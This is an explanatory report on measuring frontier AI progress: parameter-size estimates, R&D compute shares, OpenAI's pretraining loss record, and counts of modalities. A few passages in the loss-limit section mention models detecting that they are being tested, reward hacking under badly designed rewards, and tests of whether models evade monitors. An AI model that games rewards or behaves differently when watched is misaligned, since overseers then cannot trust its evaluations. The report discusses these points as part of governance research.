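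Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Company disclosures since then are consistent with that forecast. In December 2024 the best open-weight models, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. By 2026 the largest was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Elon Musk, one of the few heads of a leading company to give figures for closed models, told investors that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had half of the 6 trillion parameters planned for Grok 5, or 3 trillion each, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*.

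Parameter counts have not grown steadily, though. In July 2026, Musk announced Grok 4.6 with 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.7 with 2.1 trillion, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*. Both are smaller than Grok 4, going by the size he gave for it earlier. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to which model is more advanced, even within one company.

### Estimating size from factual knowledge

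Outsiders have to infer the size of a closed model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposes estimating it by asking the model obscure factual questions. Better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, but a model has to store facts it cannot work out, such as the year a provincial museum opened. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate its size.

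Li, who works at the AI company Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Six models of increasing size, from half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, served to sort the questions. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line:

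A = α × log₁₀ N + β

A is the average share of correct answers across the tiers, and N here is the total number of parameters. The slope α is 0.159, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to A. Inverting the fitted line gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate.

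Two of Li's results are useful even if one doubts the size estimates. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters do (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which supports the idea that all the experts store facts. Models released in 2026 also scored barely higher on these facts than models of the same size from 2023. Over roughly the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at constant size. Ordinary benchmarks therefore can't be used to estimate a model's size, and size is a poor guide to what a model can do.

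The estimates for closed models are much less certain. Li's first version, in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that spread widely online. Li had deducted points for wrong answers, and two outside reviewers who reran the analysis found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and made the fitted line too flat. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model. The reviewers also judged 131 questions ambiguous or wrong. Li credits them in the revised paper, which drops the penalty for wrong answers.

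| Analysis of GPT-5.5 | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| The reviewers' corrections | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Li's revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

The central estimates differ by a factor of more than six, mostly because the analysts scored the answers differently. Quality of fit cannot be used to choose between them. Li reports that changing the penalty alters R² by no more than 0.03 but changes some estimates two- to threefold. The intervals in the table omit this uncertainty because each assumes one scoring method.

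Small changes in score produce large changes in estimated size, because ten times as many parameters add only 16 points. One percentage point changes the estimate by about 16 per cent, and ten points change it more than fourfold. Anything else that shifts the score by a few points can therefore be mistaken for a difference in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 17.3 points higher when it reasons before answering, which on Li's line would make the same model about twelve times larger. Refusals lower the estimate. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 comes out at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the later models' tendency not to answer when unsure, and treats such figures as lower bounds.

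The revised method can be checked against a few figures from elsewhere. Li gives estimates for the two Grok models, and estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o can be calculated from the fitted line and the scores Li reports (68.6 and 65.4 per cent).

| Model | Figure from another source | From Li's method | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion (Musk) | 2.1 trillion | 0.6–6.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion (Musk) | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
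| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | 0.6 trillion | 0.2–2.0 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 trillion (Erdil) | 0.4 trillion | 0.1–1.2 trillion |

All four outside figures fall within the intervals, which is mildly encouraging, but each interval spans a factor of ten. The method does worse on the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Erdil's estimate implies that GPT-4o is about nine times smaller than GPT-4, whereas the recall scores imply a factor of only 1.6. One of the two must be far off, or GPT-4's reported size is wrong. Li's calibration set also has very few models of a trillion parameters or more, so the estimates people most want, those for the largest models, are extrapolations. The method can probably distinguish a model of 100 billion parameters from one of several trillion, but it cannot establish whether GPT-5.5 is larger than GPT-4 was.

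### Estimating size from hardware

A different approach is to estimate what size of model a developer could train and serve with the chips available. One detailed outside estimate from 2026 does this for each year from 2023 to 2031, without using inside information about any particular model.

The first step sets an upper limit from the speed of memory. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, so a model that occupies more memory generates text more slowly. Suppose that a model should produce up to 80 tokens a second, and that a standard trick yields three tokens per pass. Each pass may then take at most 37.5 milliseconds. If the model is spread over n machines that work one after the other, and parameters fill half of the memory, a pass takes about

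(n + 1) / 2 × the time one machine needs to read its whole memory

The other half of the memory holds the text that users are working on. Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 linked processor packages, reads its whole memory in 24 milliseconds, so at most two racks can work in sequence. Together they have room for about 27 trillion parameters at half a byte each. By the same reasoning, two of the older H100 servers can work in sequence, but their much smaller memory holds only 1.3 trillion parameters in total. On this account, flagship models shrank after GPT-4 partly because the servers of the time could not run anything larger at an acceptable speed.

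The second step uses the hardware formula to estimate training compute for a 2026 flagship, assuming 200,000 H100s run for three months at 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic. That gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 times the compute of Grok 4.

The third step divides this compute between parameters and data. Published experiments suggest that, for a model with eight times as many total as active parameters, the best results for a given amount of compute come from about 120 training tokens per active parameter. Putting D = 120 × N into the formula gives C = 720 × N², and N is then about 1.3 trillion. The number of tokens follows from the same formula:

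D = C / (6 × N) = 1.3 × 10²⁷ / (6 × 1.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹⁴

That is about 167 trillion tokens, nearly eleven times as many as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on. If the model had eight times as many total parameters as active ones, it would have about 10 trillion in total, well within the memory limit. These are outsiders' estimates of what a well-resourced developer would build, and no company has confirmed them.

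This reasoning constrains the number of active parameters fairly well but the total hardly at all. Because the active count grows with the square root of compute, a threefold error in compute changes it by a factor of only 1.7. The total depends much more on the assumed sparsity. If the developer instead chose thirty total parameters for every active one, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, the best ratio would be about 240 tokens per active parameter. The same compute would then suggest 0.95 trillion active parameters and more than 28 trillion in total, slightly above the memory limit.

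Developers can also exceed the memory limit by accepting slower output or spreading a model over more machines. GPT-4, at a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and Grok 3, at 3 trillion, were both too large for two H100 servers, and both came out before GB200 racks were widely available. Companies can also choose to stay well below the limit, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o if Erdil's estimate is roughly right.

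Despite these weaknesses, the calculation highlights data as a constraint. It assumes that developers have about 200 trillion distinct tokens to train on, roughly half of them text, so a run of 167 trillion tokens would use most of the supply. Larger runs would have to repeat data or put more of their compute into parameters, and models would then grow faster than they would with unlimited data. Developers separately measure pretraining loss to determine whether larger runs continue to improve text prediction.

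### What the final training run leaves out

All of these estimates cover the final training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining. Before that run, a company uses compute to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with spending on this earlier work at three companies.

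| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The other two became possible when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent. Denain and Wu took the training compute of the models each company released, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into money:

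cost = FLOP / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The compute estimates assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining. They match each period's spending with the models released about three months later, because companies pay for compute well before a release.

The exact shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, but this is an underestimate because the spending total still includes video research. Under any plausible assumption, final runs would remain a minority of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and country.

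These are shares of spending. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations. Denain and Wu could not measure the size of this effect.

If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from others can reach a similar result for much less. That competitor should then devote a larger share of its compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

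The training runs behind the fivefold trend can grow because a company has more compute or because it moves compute from experiments to the final run. If OpenAI raised the share used for final runs from 10 to 20 per cent, those runs could double in size without any increase in its research budget, and an outsider who watched only the largest runs would overestimate how fast its total effort was growing. With one period of data for each company, outsiders cannot yet tell whether the share is changing.

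## OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code. The developer then trains this base model further, largely by reinforcement learning, to hold conversations, reason and use tools. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts data it has not seen. Leading developers track this number closely but have rarely published it. In November 2026 OpenAI released its record going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

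### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a test text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Over a text of T tokens, it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token in position t and p is the probability the model gave it after reading all the tokens before it. This average is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is its exponential, so researchers also call L the log-perplexity:

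perplexity = e^L

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

The table converts Pachocki's approximate values. Its last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens, which equals one divided by the perplexity.

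| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These conversions assume natural logarithms, the convention in machine learning. If OpenAI had used base 2, the first three perplexities would be 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69.

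The differences in loss look small for models so far apart in ability. One reason is that much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names, and these tokens lower the average loss for every model. If four fifths of the tokens had zero loss, a fall in the average from 0.91 to 0.76 would be a fall from 4.55 to 3.8 on the remaining fifth. That is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens instead of about 95.

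### Pachocki's case

Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. In his simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a compressor, and then elicits particular abilities through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Loss measures how good the compressor is, and he considers the compressor the source of the other abilities.

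He argues that loss has stayed informative while benchmarks have not. Most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and models had largely saturated the tests from their period by the time of GPT-4. Teams have kept lowering loss for years, and each reduction has improved models' general ability.

Pachocki also points to the abilities that appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5, at a loss of 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning written out before the answer), which led OpenAI to train models specifically to reason. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models open mathematics problems for more than a year before they switched to a model at about 0.76, which started producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks something similar could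 happen in pretraining research as early as 2027.

He concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and he does not know what to expect at 0.68 to 0.70. This seriously limits the record's use in forecasting. A comment on GPT-3 in an older forum thread, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, made the same objection to a similar measure, saying that nothing about a score of 0.80 explains why a model is useful there when one at 0.90 is largely useless. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that the link between lower loss and the jump in mathematics may not be causal, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. The record covers too few models to separate the effect of lower loss from that of the other improvements.

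Pachocki agrees with the related complaint that predicting tokens is not a task anyone cares about, but says loss is worth tracking because improvements in it can lead to entirely new abilities, which existing tests may not cover. This is a good reason to test a model more widely after a large fall in loss, though it doesn't help anyone decide what to test for.

### The fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the record to measure how fast loss was falling. It plotted the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The record covers 13 models, but the fit excludes an unreleased internal one. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.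 At the new rate, loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. The steeper line is also based on less than a year of releases.

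The slower line also fits the earlier period poorly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the line's rate. It then hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was little different from GPT-4 on this measure, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned loss to the level GPT-4.5 had already reached. If the model at 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, loss has fallen by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year since GPT-3.5, between two and three times the slower line's rate.

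gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat.

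Pachocki gives a similar explanation. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If he is right, it would be a mistake to extrapolate the steep line for several years, because a company can use up a backlog only once. But the old rate isn't the natural forecast either, because it reflects two years in which pretraining had stalled.

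### Whether the acceleration is a measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data. All the models are tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. But in a small test, a few files that suit one model's training can noticeably shift that model's loss.

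Another possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. This error would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

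The choice of test data is probably a bigger problem. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and a developer can improve a model's predictions of code by adding more code to the training data, without a matching gain elsewhere. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared models by benchmark scores rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had been trained on different data. In their small-scale experiments, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If data matters nearly as much at OpenAI, some of the improvement on code could come from changes in the training data. Pachocki himself says that predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

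Evidence from two other companies makes it less likely that the change is purely an artefact. Microsoft used the same test set with OpenAI's permission, and its base model MAI-2 scored 0.819 with the same tokenizer. This is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so a model trained outside OpenAI can also score about that low. Anthropic then published its own curve, measured on different data, and METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that the contrast is weaker partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. These results make the direction of the change at OpenAI credible, but not the exact factor.

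### What loss leaves out

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models learned to work through hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. This is because most of the gains came after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning that taught models to reason before answering. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures are in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

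| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but the second-lowest score. Scores also rose across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 140, with almost identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

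Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure, and accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing loss. He could reply, based on his broader account, that reinforcement learning draws out abilities already latent in the base model. GPT-4's skill with chains of thought supports this. But if any later ability counts as having been latent, no result could contradict the account. The account also implies that an observer who knows only a model's loss can't tell how much of its potential the developer has used.

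OpenAI's pretraining loss and its capability scores accelerated at different times. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024, OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Its loss was flat at the time. The loss started falling much faster in early 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching acceleration.

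Three METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in December 2026. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes a result that fits this hypothesis. Progress sped up on other metrics around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Loss and capability scores are best read as measuring two different things, which OpenAI improved at different times.

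### The unknown floor

Loss can't reach zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know what a programmer would name the next variable. Researchers often describe the effect of training compute C with a curve of the form

L = E + A / C^α

where A and α are constants fitted to experiments and E is the floor, the unpredictability that remains however large the training run. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of L − E, so steady growth in compute produces smaller and smaller falls in L. A sudden acceleration like the one in 2026 therefore needs a burst of compute, better methods or both.

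Nobody knows E for OpenAI's code. If it were 0.3, the drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.65, the same drop would have removed more than half. Pachocki expects visible progress to slow near the floor, but small gains there to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This may be true, but a forecaster who saw loss level off could not tell from the curve alone whether AI progress was slowing or loss was nearing its floor.

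### Comparing developers

Pachocki admits that developers use different test sets and training data, and expects that they can find ways to compare base models if they agree to be open. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

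Loss in bits per byte still depends on the test set. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic measured several open-weight base models on three kinds of held-out data. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra were almost equal on private code (0.202 and 0.203 bits per byte) and research papers (0.404 and 0.406), but Nemotron's loss was clearly lower on worked mathematics (0.619 against 0.678). A shared measure would need an agreed mixture of subjects, and any company whose training data resembled that mixture would have an advantage.

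### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set the next limit. He also wants shared rules for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and for challenging the safety arguments made for them. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well on such models, which will more often detect that they are being tested.

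A limit on loss would have a clear advantage over a compute threshold because a company couldn't avoid it by finding a more efficient way to reach the same loss. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

A company could still avoid the limit in other ways. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. On the figures above, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue scores instead of the intended goal. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single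 AI Speed Limit* that they could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

Kaplan expects companies to game the measured loss too. They could leave code like OpenAI's out of pretraining and train the model on it afterwards, which would keep the measured loss high without making the final model much weaker. His alternatives include a capability index applied after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors working inside the companies.

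Pachocki's and Kaplan's positions are closer than they look, because Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan's strongest objections apply to a narrower rule. Adding a capability index would catch a model such as o3, and the loss would still reveal a much stronger base model before anyone had trained it to use its abilities. But outsiders would have trouble checking the loss figures. If OpenAI published its test set, the code could end up in the training data of later models and lower their loss, so an auditor would need access to both the private test data and the unreleased models.

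## Counting what models can take in and produce

Developers usually document which modalities a model accepts and produces. Outsiders can therefore check these more easily than OpenAI's loss on its own code, which doesn't measure whether a model can read a photograph or hold a spoken conversation. GPT-3 handled only text in 2020, and by the end of 2023 Google had a model that also took in images, sound and video. A count of modalities is of limited use as an indicator of progress, because it depends heavily on the counting rule and stopped rising years ago.

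### How images, sound and video become tokens

A language model represents each token as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. For text, the model looks up a learned vector for each token. To read an image, it must turn pixels into vectors of the same length.

Google's Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model with about 12 billion parameters, does this unusually directly. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, call the design "encoder-free", and labindex, an online directory of models, gives its dimensions. The model cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a square is a list of 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. The model then computes

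v = W x + r + c

where x is that list, W is a learned matrix that turns 6,912 numbers into 3,840, and r and c are learned vectors for the square's row and column. Without r and c, the model would see the squares but not know where they belong. The result, v, is as long as the vector of a text token, so the rest of the model can process both in the same way. W has about 26.5 million entries and the two position tables have 8.6 million, which accounts for the component's 35 million or so parameters.

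The larger Gemma 4 models have a separate vision encoder, a neural network of about 550 million parameters that analyses the image before the language model receives it. For sound, a model splits the recording into short slices and turns each into a vector. Models usually treat video as a series of still images. According to Nvidia, the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, can process up to 60 seconds of video at one frame a second. It can therefore miss anything that happens between frames.

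The number of tokens per image determines how much detail the model gets. For Gemma 4, developers can set it between 70 and 1,120. Each token covers a 48-by-48-pixel square, so 1,120 tokens cover about 2.6 million pixels, more than a full-HD screen has. Seventy tokens cover about 160,000, so a screenshot would have to shrink to roughly 535 by 300 pixels, too few for small text to be readable. A minute of video takes 4,200 tokens at the lowest setting and 67,200 at the highest. Two models that both accept images may therefore take in very different amounts of detail.

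To produce images token by token, a model needs a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, like the one for text, and a program that turns those tokens into pixels. Google's first Gemini models could produce images this way, according to their technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

### One model or several

A company can build a voice assistant by joining three models. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes an answer, and another model reads the answer aloud. The language model never receives any sound, so it can't detect a sarcastic tone or a second person in the room, and it inherits every error in the transcript. ChatGPT's voice mode worked like this until GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. Users could talk with either version, so a spoken interface doesn't show whether the language model itself takes in sound.

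Developer documentation often shows which arrangement a company uses. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its only output. It lists image generation as a tool the model can call, and marks the services for speech and live conversation as unsupported. OpenAI has other models for those. One accepts text, sound and images and answers in text and sound, according to *gpt-realtime*, a product page from the reseller OhMyGPT.

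Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's technical summaries, also has separate entries for models that specialise in images, speech, video, music and robotics. Many of them share the name Gemini, so "Gemini can make videos" may be true of the product family but not of the flagship model.

### The record since GPT-3

The table gives the modalities that developers announced for each model itself, without the tools or other models that a product may add.

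| Model | Date | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | text | text |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | text, images | text |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | text, images, audio, video | text, images |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | text, images | text |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | text, images, audio, video | text, images, audio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | text, images, audio, video | text |
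| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | text, images, audio, video | text |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | at least text, images | text |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | at least text, images, video | text |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | text, images | text |

The rows for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon give minimum counts. Claude Fable 5.1 must accept images because it operates computers from screenshots. Gemini 4 Argon can read charts and long videos, as Moon (2026) reported in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The GPT-6.2 Astra row comes from TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and matches OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra.

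GPT-6.2 Astra has the same entry as GPT-4, although the two models are more than three and a half years apart and differ greatly in ability. It also has fewer modalities than GPT-4o. Google's flagships went from two kinds of output to one. The companies moved sound and image generation into specialised models, presumably because those are easier to price and update separately.

The result changes again if one counts a product instead of a model. These are the totals for GPT-6 Astra:

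| System | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 2 | 1 |
| With its image-generation tool | 2 | 2 |
| With that tool and gpt-realtime | 3 | 3 |

Counting modalities when they are announced also gives a different history from counting them when they become available. OpenAI announced image input with GPT-4 in March 2023 but didn't offer it to ChatGPT's subscribers until September. It launched GPT-4o with four input and three output modalities, but customers could at first use only text and image input and text output. The new voice mode reached most paying users four months after the launch, and image output arrived after ten months. The delay was short for Gemini 4 Argon. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Google released it generally on 13 October.

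Even the list of categories varies. *GPT-6 Astra*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, separates speech from other audio and treats embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) as a kind of output. Google's *Gemini models* lists PDF files as an input of Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside text and images. Google's documents also differ on a single video model. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists four inputs (text, images, audio and video) and two outputs (video and sound). Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists audio as "not supported", which leaves three inputs, and includes text as one of the two outputs.

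With four categories, no model can score above four, and Gemini 1.0 reached that limit for inputs in 2023. A forecaster could add robot movements, three-dimensional worlds or the biological sequences that the EU AI Act mentions, but the maximum score would then depend on who wrote the list. The categories also overlap. For example, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept video files, but a programmer can extract frames from a video and send them as images.

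The number of modalities a model handles also does not rise with its size. In the Gemma 4 family, three of the smaller models accept audio and the largest does not, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. The date on which a modality first becomes available is still useful because it marks a new kind of task that AI can attempt, but this can happen only once for each modality.

### Finer measures

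Forecasters can measure how much of a modality a model can handle, as well as whether it can handle it at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro can process up to three hours of video, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which is 180 times the limit for the largest Gemma 4 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts at most 1,048,576 tokens, so a three-hour video leaves no more than 97 tokens for each second of pictures and sound. Longer videos therefore have to be represented in less detail, and a forecaster would need to record both length and detail.

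Response time matters more for speech. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, from December 2026, reports that its new voice model starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, down from more than a second for its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live. On Tau Voice v2, a test of voice agents, its score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 per cent. Google obtained the higher score with the model set to reason at length, so callers may not get the fastest responses and the best answers at the same time.

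Benchmarks test whether a model understands what it receives, but developers keep changing which ones they report. In 2023, Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini 1.0 model, beat the best earlier result on all 20 multimodal benchmarks that Google examined. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra three years later, it reported results on two tests that did not exist when Gemini 1.0 came out: OSWorld, which tests operating a computer, and ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding items on a screen.

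The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, takes a broader approach. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI with human skills on nine scales of five levels each, including language and vision. On the language scale, the OECD includes modalities in the description of most levels:

| Level | Modalities | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | text only | one |
| 2 | two | the best-resourced ones |
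| 3 | most | a variety |
| 4 | all | highly diverse, including some with few resources |
| 5 | real-world multimodal input | any, learned from small datasets |

The OECD puts the most advanced language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, at roughly level 3. The level combines six dimensions that need not advance together: modality, meaning, languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. On modality alone, Gemini 1.0 would arguably have qualified for level 4 in 2023, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which takes two types of input, would be at level 2. On reasoning, the order would be reversed. A change in a model's overall level would therefore be hard to interpret without separate ratings for each dimension.

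The published ratings are also out of date. They describe language models as struggling with reasoning and use GPT-4o as the example on the social interaction scale. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and intends to develop them with researchers. The indicators currently provide only a snapshot, and because the levels are ordinal, even repeated ratings would not give a growth rate.

Epoch AI's database is a more promising source of long time series. It tracks more than 3,700 models and lists each one's domain, such as language, vision or biology, so anyone can calculate what share of each year's models were multimodal. But a domain is an area of application, so this field doesn't distinguish a model that only takes images as input from one that also generates them. The thinner coverage of audio would also affect the result. A rising share would be good evidence that developers were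 working on multimodal models, but weaker evidence of what those models could do.

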